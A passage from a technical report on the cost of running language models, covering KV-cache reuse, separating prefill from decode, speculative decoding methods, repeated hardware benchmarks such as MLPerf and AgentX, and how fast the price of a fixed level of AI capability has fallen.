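The sample comes from the researchers' circle of users, but other data show similar proportions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 Claude Code sessions with a median of 142,000 input and 444 output tokens per request. These sessions are probably longer than usual, since SemiAnalysis included only those with at least 20 requests.

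The total cost falls by much less than 23×, because prefix caching does not reduce the cache reads during decoding. At 100 kB per token, a history of 119,000 tokens fills 11.9 GB, so only one such request would fit on an H100 beside the example model's weights. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, but Zhu and colleagues found that these tokens still made up 59.5% of the cost. At the full price, the bill would have been about six times as high. Much of this saving offsets work that agents create by resending their history at every step.

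The cache could avoid more prefill if it lasted longer. Most misses occurred because the provider discarded the history while a person paused to read or type. Misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did, so a perfect cache would cut the remaining prefill nearly fivefold. Engines can move idle caches to cheaper memory or to a store that many machines share, and they can choose more carefully what to discard. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) used information about an agent's tool calls to predict which caches the agent would need again. In vLLM, this reduced the number of discarded caches by a factor of up to 2–2.6 and the time to complete all the sessions by a factor of up to about 3.5.

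### Separating prefill from decode

Prefill and decode interfere when they share a chip. In the running example, a decoding step for 24 users takes 27 milliseconds, while an 8,192-token prompt needs about 490 milliseconds of arithmetic. If the chip processes the new prompt all at once, all 24 users wait about half a second for their next token.

Chunked prefill, another vLLM default, divides the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decoding step. With pieces of 512 tokens, the example prompt would need 16 steps of about 39 milliseconds each. This avoids a long pause but slows every user's response during those steps.

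Running the phases on different machines avoids this. One group of chips processes prompts and sends the KV caches to another group, which generates the answers. Each group can then use its own batch size and type of chip. Transferring an 8,192-token cache of 0.82 GB would take about 16 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s link.

Separating prefill from decode can increase goodput, which Pan and Li define as the number of requests per second that a system completes within a latency target. If running the two phases together would miss the target, the operator has to use smaller batches. Separation allows larger batches again, though it does not reduce the arithmetic for each request. An operator with no latency target, such as one that processes documents overnight, has less reason to separate the phases.

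The size of the gain in practice is hard to determine because operators usually separate prefill from decoding at the same time as they make other changes. The vLLM project, for example, reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip for a DeepSeek-style model, but that system also spread the experts over many chips, balanced the load between them and overlapped two batches.

### Speculative decoding

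Instead of generating one token per pass, a model can check several proposed tokens at once, just as it processes a prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use a small draft model to make the proposals:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The full model processes all of them in one pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
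3. The software goes through the tokens in order. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the full model gave it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p ÷ q).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the full model's probabilities.

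This procedure produces each token exactly as often as the full model would. Suppose the full model gives A 60% and B 40%, while the draft model gives A 80% and B 20%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time and the software accepts it with probability 60 ÷ 80, so A appears 60% of the time. The software replaces every rejected A with B, which adds 20% to the 20% that the draft model proposed, so B appears 40% of the time. In general, if the full model gives a token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the token appears with probability min(p, q) from accepted drafts plus max(0, p − q) from replacements, which add up to p.

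Real outputs can still differ slightly because chips round numbers differently when they process different batches. Liu and colleagues found that average answer lengths varied from 674 to 737 tokens across batch sizes without speculative decoding, and over a similar range with it.

If the software accepts each drafted token with probability α, one check produces on average

tokens per check = (1 − α<sup>γ+1</sup>) ÷ (1 − α)

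With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, each cycle produces an average of (1 − 0.328) ÷ 0.2 = 3.4 tokens. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a pass of the full model, drafting four adds 20% to the time for each cycle. Generation is then 3.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2.8 times as fast, provided the chip can check five tokens as quickly as one. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speedup of 2–3× on an 11-billion-parameter model, compared with a standard implementation.

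The arithmetic increases, however. The full model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, and a poorly matched draft wastes much more:

| Acceptance rate, with four drafted tokens | Tokens per check | Full model's arithmetic per token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 3.0× |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.2× |
| 80% | 3.4 | 1.5× |
| 90% | 4.1 | 1.2× |

The draft model must also be fast. Liu and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft, and a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter draft. On school mathematics problems, the smaller pair had a higher acceptance rate (81% against 75%) but sped up substantially less. Its draft model took an estimated 37.5% as long as the full model to generate each token, compared with 12.5% for the larger pair.

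Sometimes the software needs no draft model and can instead search the earlier text for a phrase that matches the most recent words, then propose whatever followed it. This works poorly on most tasks, but it was up to twice as fast as the trained draft models on code edits that repeated much of the prompt.

### EAGLE-3 and its successors

Most current draft models reuse the full model's calculations. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds one small layer that reads values from early, middle and late layers of the full model and predicts the next few tokens. During training, the layer continues from its own predictions, as it must in use.

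EAGLE-3's reported speed-ups of 3.0–6.5× for one request at a time were measured against Hugging Face's general-purpose Transformers library. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of chat questions, the speed-up over this baseline was 4.4×. In SGLang, EAGLE-3 raised the same model's speed from 158 to 373 tokens per second, a speed-up of 2.4×. The gain was smaller because SGLang is already well optimised, so drafting can save less time.

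EAGLE-3 drafts one token at a time. *DFlash* (2026) describes a draft model that proposes a block of 16 tokens in one pass. It reports an average speed-up of 4.9× (2.4 times the speed of EAGLE-3) when the model always picks the most likely token, and 4.1× (2.2 times the speed of EAGLE-3) when it samples at random. These measurements also used the Transformers library.

Much of DFlash's lead over EAGLE-3 came from differences in training and testing. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, retrained six types of draft on the same data and ran them all in SGLang. With random sampling, DFlash was 3.0 times as fast as plain decoding and EAGLE-3 was 2.5 times as fast, which cut the lead from 2.2× to 1.2×. On school mathematics problems, the gap between the fastest and slowest of four methods fell from 4.60 times plain decoding speed in the original papers to 1.53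 times.

Block drafting still seems to be a real improvement. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) also trained the competing drafters under equal conditions, and its improved block drafter reached a 2.59× speedup in vLLM, compared with 1.48× for EAGLE-3. The size of the advantage depends on the model, tasks and settings.

Drafts can also fail when a prompt is unlike the small layer's training data. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) attributes this to "attention drift", in which the layer pays more attention to its own guesses and less to the start of the text as the draft grows. Normalising the layer's inputs made it more stable, and the full model accepted up to twice as many tokens per check on long texts.

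### When speculation stops saving compute

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, but it competes with batching, which fills the same units with other users' requests. The estimates below show this competition in the running example, assuming short texts, an acceptance rate of 80%, four drafted tokens and no drafting time.

| Requests in the batch | Step without speculation | Step with speculation | Effect on total throughput |
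|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 20 ms | 3.4× |
| 64 | 20 ms | 20 ms | 3.4× |
| 128 | 20 ms | 38 ms | 1.8× |
| 224 | 20 ms | 67 ms | 1.0× |
| 400 | 24 ms | 120 ms | 0.7× |

Real systems lose the benefit sooner, because drafting takes time and chips do not reach their peak speed. In most experiments the gain falls steadily as the batch grows:

| Method, model and engine | Small batch | Large batch |
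|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang | 1.40× at 2 | 0.99× at 64 |
| EAGLE-3, Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang | 1.81× at 2 | 1.38× at 64 |
| EAGLE, Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 1.73× at 1 | 1.21× at 128 |
| EAGLE-3 with 21 drafted tokens, Qwen3-8B, SGLang | 1.85× at 1 | below 1× at 64 |
| EAGLE 3.1, Kimi K2.6, vLLM | 2.03× at 1 | 1.66× at 16 |

The fourth method checks several alternative continuations at once. This slightly raised the number of accepted tokens but wasted most of the work, because the full model accepted fewer than 10% of the drafted tokens.

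Speculative decoding performs worse for agents. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on Qwen3-8B in vLLM. EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times faster than plain decoding for one request, but slower once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. The full model rejected 53% of the tokens EAGLE-3 drafted. The paper's method, which searches for repeated text only within the same kind of step, such as reasoning or tool use, lowered the rejection rate to 26% and remained faster than plain decoding. *JS$^2$* (2026) found break-even batch sizes of 28 to 64 on two older types of chip, above which drafting even one token could slow the system down.

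*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that operators should use speculative decoding for speed or batching for throughput, but not both. The table shows that this rule is too strict, since EAGLE-3 still raised throughput by 38% at a batch size of 64. The distinction between speed and throughput still matters, because a faster answer lowers the compute per answer only if the chip also produces more tokens in total than it would with the best available batch size.

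In the short-text example, the chip produces at most about 17 tokens per millisecond without speculation, using a batch of 333, and at most 11 with speculation, using a batch of 67. An operator with enough users and no need for speed should therefore turn speculation off. Erdil instead models speculation at a fixed cost per token. At an acceptance rate of 80%, it raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B. Because the cost per token does not change, the benefit is faster answers rather than less compute per answer.

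Speculation saves compute when something other than arithmetic limits the batch size. With 8,192 tokens of context, only 24 requests fit on the example chip. Checking five tokens for each request takes 7 milliseconds of arithmetic, less than the 20 milliseconds the chip spends reading weights. The chip also reads each KV cache only once for all five tokens. Total throughput could rise by up to 3.4×, or 2.8× if drafting adds 20% to the step time. A latency target that keeps batches small can have a similar effect.

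The best setting for speculative decoding also changes during the day as traffic changes. Operators do not set the batch size directly, because it depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes. In *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, Kong (2026) estimates the average batch size by multiplying the arrival rate by the time each request takes. If two requests arrive per second and each takes ten seconds, the average batch size is 20. As traffic grows, the batch gets larger and the gain from speculation shrinks.

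DeepSeek's drafting method adjusts automatically to the load on the engine. *DSpark* (2026) describes the version for DeepSeek-V4, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the details for the later model. The method drafts five tokens in one pass and estimates the chance that the full model will accept each. The scheduler compares these estimates with measurements of the engine's speed under different loads, then chooses how many tokens to check for each request to maximise the whole system's throughput.

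## Repeated benchmarks on the same hardware

The gains from these methods do not multiply, because each method shortens only part of a decoding step. Suppose a step takes 20 milliseconds, with 12 spent reading the weights and 8 reading the KV caches. Shrinking the weights by 4× cuts their reading time to 3 milliseconds, so the step takes 11. Halving the caches as well cuts their reading time to 4 milliseconds, so the step takes 7. The combined gain is 20 ÷ 7, or 2.9×, although multiplying 4 by 2 would suggest 8×.

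The gain from one method also depends on which methods the operator has already applied. Halving the caches first would shorten the step from 20 milliseconds to 16, a gain of 1.25×. Halving them after shrinking the weights shortens it from 11 to 7, a gain of 1.57×. Gains from separate experiments, each with its own baseline, therefore do not combine into a yearly rate.

A repeated benchmark avoids this problem by measuring all the changes together. Engineers run a model on a chip, then run it again on the same chip some months later with newer software. The ratio of the two results is the software gain.

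This ratio covers only one model, so it misses most of what distillation and new model designs contribute. Benchmarks also supply a steady load, while a live service has quiet hours. Until recently, most benchmarks used prompts of fixed length with no earlier conversation to reuse.

### MLPerf Inference

The longest-running series is MLPerf Inference, which MLCommons publishes about twice a year. Its data-centre suite measures how fast systems process inputs and produce results with a trained model (MLCommons, *MLPerf Inference*). Companies test their own systems and submit the results. In the closed division they compete only on hardware and software, according to AIwire (2025), while the open division allows new model designs.

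Each model has several test scenarios. Offline tests measure throughput with no limit on waiting time, while server tests set limits. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons limits the 99th-percentile wait to two seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later token. Closed-division systems must also reach 99% of the accuracy of an 8-bit reference version. A company can therefore switch to 4-bit numbers between rounds and count the speed-up as a software gain, as long as it still meets the accuracy target.

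The gains that MLCommons announces usually include the effect of new chips. AIwire reports that the best score for Llama 2 70B rose 3.3× in the year to April 2025, while the median score doubled. The best systems then improved by up to another 50% in six months, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). These figures do not separate software gains from hardware gains.

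MLPerf rounds v5.1 (September 2025) and v6.0 (April 2026) both include results for NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. NVIDIA compared the closed-division results from the two rounds after dividing them by the number of chips, which is not an official MLPerf measure. The first three columns of figures below come from that comparison.

| Test on GB300 | Tokens per second per chip, v5.1 | Tokens per second per chip, v6.0 | Gain in about seven months | Estimated gain in the year to v6.1 |
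|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× | 2.8–4.4× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× | 1.7–2.7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× | 1.5–2.4× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× | 1.2–1.9× |

The last column is an estimate based on a single figure for v6.1, which MLCommons published in September 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts the software gain since v6.0 at "up to 1.6x", without a breakdown by model. The low end of each range assumes no further gain after v6.0, and the high end assumes the full 1.6×. Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year, which is more than even the highest of these figures.

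NVIDIA attributes the DeepSeek-R1 gains mainly to ordinary engineering. Its engineers wrote faster kernels (the small programs that run on the chip), merged several kernels into one and divided prompts more evenly among the chips. For a new "interactive" test, which requires five times the server test's minimum speed per user, they also separated prefill from decode, spread the experts over more chips and drafted up to three extra tokens per pass.

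Server throughput for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 50% of offline throughput in v5.1 to 82% in v6.0. Its 2.77× server gain is the product of a 1.68× improvement in offline throughput and a 1.65× gain from narrowing this gap. For Llama 3.1 405B, server throughput rose from 76% to 96% of offline throughput. Less of the gap now remains, so server results will probably improve more slowly from here. Server throughput can exceed offline throughput, though, as NVIDIA's v6.0 result on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did by about 5%.

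The measured gain also depends on which submissions are compared. The 2.77× figure compares NVIDIA's first result with a later one from Nebius, a cloud company. In the same round as the Nebius result, a system of four GB300 racks generated 1,555,110 tokens per second in the DeepSeek-R1 server test, or about 5,400 per chip. With that result, the gain since v5.1 would be 1.9×. Some of the difference is probably overhead from coordinating 288 chips, but the lower figure is more relevant to a buyer with four racks.

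### Throughput at a given speed

MLPerf results are six months apart and come from the companies that sell the systems. According to *About InferenceX*, by the research company SemiAnalysis, participants in such tests often submit software built for the benchmark, so the results do not reflect the performance customers get. SemiAnalysis' own benchmark, InferenceX (launched as InferenceMAX), runs nightly with recent software versions on hundreds of combinations of chips and engines, according to Tom's Hardware.

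InferenceX reports a curve for each combination. The benchmark runs an engine with different numbers of simultaneous users and plots throughput per chip against the speed each user gets. The curve slopes downwards because larger batches raise total throughput but slow each answer. Better software moves the whole curve outwards, but the size of the gain depends on where along the curve it is measured.

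The 30-billion-parameter example shows how large this effect can be. On an H100, a decoding step takes at least 20 milliseconds, plus 0.27 milliseconds for each request with 8,192 tokens of context. Suppose an engine takes 10% longer, or 22 milliseconds plus 0.3 milliseconds per request, and engineers then eliminate the extra time.

| Longest acceptable step | Requests before | Requests after | Gain in throughput |
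|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (memory is full) | 24 | 24 | 1.1× |
| 25 ms (40 tokens per second for each user) | 10 | 18 | 1.8× |
| 22.5 ms (44 tokens per second for each user) | 1 | 9 | 9× |

The same improvement gives a 10% gain to an operator that processes documents overnight and a 9× gain to one that promises 44 tokens per second. Almost any improvement looks very large when the promised speed is close to the fastest the engine can reach. This helps explain why the MLPerf server results, which have to meet time limits, improved more than the offline ones.

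Comparisons between chips have the same problem. vLLM (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system achieved 7.8 times the throughput per chip of the older GB200 at the same speed per user. Each chip has only 5 times the 4-bit compute throughput and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so neither increase alone accounts for the gain.

### AgentX

That comparison used AgentX, the agent benchmark that SemiAnalysis added to InferenceX in August 2026. Earlier InferenceX tests sent single prompts with fixed input and output lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. AgentX replays recorded coding sessions, including their growing histories, pauses for tool calls and parallel sub-agents.

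SemiAnalysis replaces the original text and code in the recordings with synthetic tokens, keeping the lengths, the timing and the pattern of repeated text. Each test starts partway through the conversations with a warmed-up cache, then measures performance for one hour at each setting for the number of simultaneous agents. Each agent waits for an answer before sending its next request, so a faster system completes more requests and may handle a slightly different mix of them.

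Synthetic text also makes speculative decoding hard to test, because a draft model might predict it unusually well or badly. AgentX therefore fixes the number of accepted tokens at a value measured separately for each combination of model and draft model. It can measure how efficiently an engine handles drafts, but not how often drafted tokens would be accepted on the original code.

To limit tuning for the test, Quilici and colleagues mainly use the public versions of vLLM and SGLang with those projects' recommended settings. Engineers have still proposed more than 70 changes to open-source serving software with AgentX as the target. Quilici and colleagues expect most of the improvements to carry over to production traffic. This seems reasonable for changes that help with long histories and cache reuse, which agent services need anyway. An operator whose users send short, unrelated questions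 would gain less.

According to NVIDIA (2026), MLCommons published the first results from its newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, in November 2026, and the test includes agent workloads. With only one round so far, the results can't show whether software has improved performance over time.

### Eleven times faster in 19 days

SemiAnalysis also reports the most dramatic software gain in this evidence, an 11-fold improvement on AMD's MI355X in under 19 days. This cannot be a sustained rate of progress, because over a year it would multiply throughput by about 10<sup>20</sup>.

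An 11-fold gain on an unchanged chip means that the first version of the software delivered at most 9% of what the chip could do at that point on the curve, which shows how poor the starting point was. Part of the gain may also come from the speed at which SemiAnalysis compared the two versions, since a 10% improvement is enough to produce a 9× gain in the example above.

Poor starting points are common because an engine needs kernels suited to both the chip and the model. For example, when SemiAnalysis published the first outside results for Google's TPUv7 in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (September 2026), the public software still lacked optimised speculative decoding and separate prefill and decode. Both methods were already in use on NVIDIA chips. TPUv7 results will probably jump once engineers add them, even though neither method is new.

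A new model can restart the tuning process on a chip that has been on sale for some time. In September 2026, a cluster of 512 MI355X chips had the highest total throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf v6.1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). A month later, vLLM (2026) described new attention kernels for running a newly released model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, on AMD's MI350-series chips, the family that includes the MI355X. But a new chip does not always perform poorly at first. Vera Rubin can run vLLM's existing kernels because its design is close to the previous generation's, although vLLM expects further gains from tuning.

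The GB300 results fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 and the GB300 both entered MLPerf in v5.1, and the model's offline throughput on the chip rose by 68% over the next seven months. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a simpler dense design, gained 21% on the same chip over the same period. Some of the difference may come from the designs, since DeepSeek-R1's mixture-of-experts design gives engineers more to balance and overlap. Because the GB300 was also new, even the 21% gain, equivalent to about 1.4× a year, probably overstates the improvement to expect when engineers have already worked on both the model and the chip for years.

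Vendors' tuning makes these gains less certain but does not invalidate them. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that chipmakers choose the systems, models and scenarios that suit them, which favours the tests where they have improved most. Other companies can often reproduce the results, though. In v6.0, AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own scores, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, and Nebius achieved the largest GB300 gain. Tuned settings evidently reach at least some cloud companies and server makers, but operators that run an engine with its default settings may see much smaller gains.

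Catching up is also getting faster. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for another model working on the MI355X in about three days, a job that Anthropic says used to take up to 12 months. Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels. If other companies can do the same, more of the catching up will happen before a chip's first public result, and repeated benchmarks will show smaller gains even though operators get good software sooner.

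## Price records for a fixed level of capability

Researchers can track the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. These price records therefore include the gains that come from new models, most of which repeated benchmarks miss.

Computation would be a better measure than price, but outsiders rarely know how many parameters a commercial model uses, which chips run it or how many requests share a batch. Sellers do publish their prices. Adding the seller's markup (the ratio of price to cost) to the cost identity gives

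price per task = markup × tokens per task × compute per token × price of compute ÷ utilisation

Yearly changes in these terms multiply. If compute per token fell 3×, the price of compute 1.3× and the markup 1.5×, the price per token would fall about 5.9×. A price series therefore overstates the algorithmic gain when chips get cheaper or markups shrink, and understates it when sellers keep part of the saving.

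### Building the series

A fixed-capability series takes four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a target score.
2. For each model, find the lowest spending that reaches the target. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this "expenditure at fixed score". Reasoning models usually score higher when they can write more, so the same model can have several costs and scores. A model that never reaches the target has no value.
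3. At each date, take the lowest cost among all the models on sale.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these lowest costs. Its slope gives the factor per year.

Epoch AI used a simpler version in a study of March 2025, with the price per million tokens in place of the cost of reaching the score. One of its series follows the cheapest model that scored at least 33% on GPQA Diamond, the result GPT-4 achieved in March 2023:

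| Release | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

Between the first and last records in the series, the price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or 27× a year. Epoch AI reports 40× a year for the same series because it uses a fitted line, which falls from $53 to 8 cents.

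The price also fell in steps. It fell by a factor of 12 in one week, when Claude 3 Haiku came out just after Mistral Large, and barely changed in the last seven months. By then the cheapest model scored 20 points above the target, so buyers were getting a better model for almost the same price, but this series doesn't measure that improvement.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by 9× to 900× a year, across six benchmarks and several target scores. The slowest declines were for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already reached. The fastest appears to be for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on four models released over seven months. The observed price in that series fell 63×, from $7.50 to $0.12. The annual rate is in the hundreds only because it is extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines had all occurred in the most recent year and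 might not persist.

### Thirteen times a year

The institute's later report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measures the cost per question instead of the price per token. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each target score, it uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. The cost has fallen by an average of 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13× a year, and Roodman and Bye add that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021.

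The average conceals large differences between subjects, and even larger ones between new and old scores:

| Series | Fall per quarter | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| Any subject, when a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75× |
| Any subject, two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a level of performance, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a score is usually large, built for capability and run with long reasoning, while smaller models built for low cost come later. Either way, the rate depends on the age of the scores in the sample. If the decline slows steadily, 13× is the rate for a score that a model first reached about 15 months earlier.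 The same pattern helps explain the 900× in the earlier study, which came from a very new score.

In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall in price. At the average rate of 13× a year, the price would have fallen about 47-fold.

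Roodman and Bye consider their figures reasonably representative but not exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Test questions can leak into training data, so a cheap new model may reach an old score without the ability that the score once indicated. A model can also match another on a benchmark but be worse at something else, as Inkling-Small is at recalling facts. A reader of their summary objected that finished work also requires retries, automated checks and a person to approve the result. These costs probably fall more slowly than the cost of answering a test question.

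### The average price across the market

Zhu uses a method that statistical agencies developed for goods such as computers, whose quality improves quickly. It estimates how much more buyers pay for better models, then removes that effect from the change in prices. For each model and month, the regression is

log price = α + β × capability + δ<sub>month</sub> + error

β is the extra price of a more capable model, and δ is the price level in a given month at constant capability. The change in δ from one month to the next is

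change in δ = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average price of the models on sale rose by 7 log points a year, while their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the whole period. At the prices buyers paid for capability, this improvement was worth 58 log points a year. The price at constant capability therefore fell by 51 log points a year (58 − 7), or a factor of 1.7 a year.

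Capability has no natural unit, so Zhu estimated it from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The result depends on how the calculation handles errors in those estimates and on which benchmarks connect older models to newer ones. Of the ten that do, Zhu could test nine for signs that models had trained on the questions, and six showed patterns consistent with such training.

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
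|---|---|---|
| Repeated random draws from the likely values (chosen in advance) | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 2.1× | 1.4× |
| Errors ignored | 2.4× | 1.5× |

Removing the suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. With errors ignored, it also halved the estimated extra price of capability, so the same improvement counted for about half as much. In two of the three cases without the suspect benchmarks, the data are also consistent with no fall.

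An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported that prices fell by 73 log points a year, or a factor of 2.1. That estimate included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from current web pages instead of archived ones. The apparent fall in August came mostly from this change of source, since the typical model available in both July and August had not changed in price.

Other market-wide records give similar rates. Zhu cites an OECD index that fell about 80% from March 2023 to January 2025, a 2.4× fall per year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These are falls of 1.9× and 1.6× per year, although a price tier is not a fixed level of capability.

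Zhu's series also falls in steps. February and September 2025 account for half the decline, mainly because DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini entered the data in those months. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Because the 18-month rate depends on so few large drops, it is of little use for predicting the next 18 months.

### How 2× and 13× can both be right

The average and minimum prices for a fixed level of capability can move very differently. Suppose four models reach a target score at $1 per task each, and a fifth then reaches it at 8 cents while the others keep their prices. The minimum price falls by 92%, but the average falls by about 18%.

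- The cheapest price falls from $1 to 8 cents, or 12.5×.
- The geometric mean, the kind of average that Zhu's log prices imply, falls from $1 to 60 cents, or 1.7×.
- A buyer who switches saves 92%, and one who stays with an old model saves nothing.

The example happens to give almost exactly the two published rates, but averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the gap remains when the average price is replaced with the lowest. Zhu also calculated the lowest price per token among models above a given level of capability. This minimum fell only 1.6× a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3× (with a range of 1.2× to 4.3×, depending on the capability estimates) for models above the 75th percentile.

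Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how long ago models first reached these capability levels. In January 2025, 14 models were already above Zhu's median and seven above the 75th percentile, so competition at these levels had started before Zhu's series began. The more relevant comparison is therefore Roodman and Bye's rate for a score two years after its first appearance, which is 4.7×. The Epoch AI series also covers a different period, starting in 2023 rather than 2025.

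The unit of measurement probably explains much of the remaining difference. Zhu's main index measures price per token, so unlike cost per question, it excludes the saving when a model needs fewer tokens to reach the same score. Zhu has token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI data from April 2025 to July 2026, too few to test the 13× figure.

The price buyers pay also depends on how quickly they switch models. Zhu weighted 2025 prices by use for 56 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Price at constant capability fell 7× a year without weights and about 21× with them, though the margin of error for the weighted rate is 5× to 58×. The sample is small and comes from a marketplace that makes switching easy, so it is probably not typical. But it suggests that Zhu's unweighted average includes many old models that get little use.

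The 13× rate therefore applies to a buyer who needs a fixed score and looks for the cheapest option every few months. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) likewise notes that the Epoch AI analysis does not measure an average price. The cheapest model's price is the better guide to the technology's efficiency, because an old model's unchanged price shows only that its seller has not cut it. However, one company can move the cheapest price more easily than the average.

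### Tokens per task

If tokens become five times cheaper but a model writes five times as many, the buyer saves nothing. Epoch AI checked six of its 2025 series and found that the cost of running a benchmark fell about as fast as the price per token, as quoted by the blog Simian Words. The gap was largest for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 200× a year and the price per token 400×. The cheapest models in that study mostly answered without long reasoning, so the result may not hold for later models.

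Reasoning models can need very different numbers of tokens to reach the same score. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI article, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Both scored about 27%. The older o4-mini used 43 million tokens at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at its low setting, or 8.6 times fewer.

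The saving in money or computation may be smaller than the saving in tokens, because a larger model can match a smaller one with less reasoning but cost more per token. If GPT-5.2's tokens cost three times as much, the cost of achieving the score would fall 2.9×. A per-token price series would record a threefold increase, so measuring the change correctly requires a series for cost per task.

Token use has risen at the frontier. Developers often get higher scores by training models to reason for longer, which partly explains why Gundlach and colleagues found that the leading models were getting more expensive to test. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress through reinforcement learning requires more and more inference. According to gu-log, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts this but thinks Ord underestimates how quickly the cost then falls. If costs fell tenfold each year, the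 upper end of Denain's estimate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

Both trends can occur together. A new capability may at first require very long reasoning, and newer models may then reach it with fewer or cheaper tokens.

Zhu could not determine whether the average price per completed task rose or fell, because the token counts were only from mid-2026. One version of the index rose 31 log points a year, another rose 79 and a third fell 48, all with margins of error that include zero. The first version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn this result.

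### The GPT-5.6 Luna price cut

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the price of the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by only 20% and kept the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5. The three largest AI companies lowered prices within weeks of each other.

The effect of Luna's fivefold price cut depends strongly on the type of price series. Zhu's data had 295 listings in July 2026, so a fivefold cut to one of them lowers the average price by about 0.5%. In a series that follows the cheapest model, the same cut lowers the price by the full factor of five only if Luna was the cheapest model both before and after. If a rival had already offered the same score at half of Luna's old price, the series would fall by a factor of 2.5.

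The effect on the yearly rate also depends on the length of the record. A one-time cut by a factor of k multiplies the rate over T years by at most

k<sup>1 ÷ T</sup>

when the rate comes from the first and last prices. For a fivefold cut, this gives:

| Length of the record | Largest effect on the factor per year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 25× |
| 18 months | 2.9× |
| 3 years | 1.7× |

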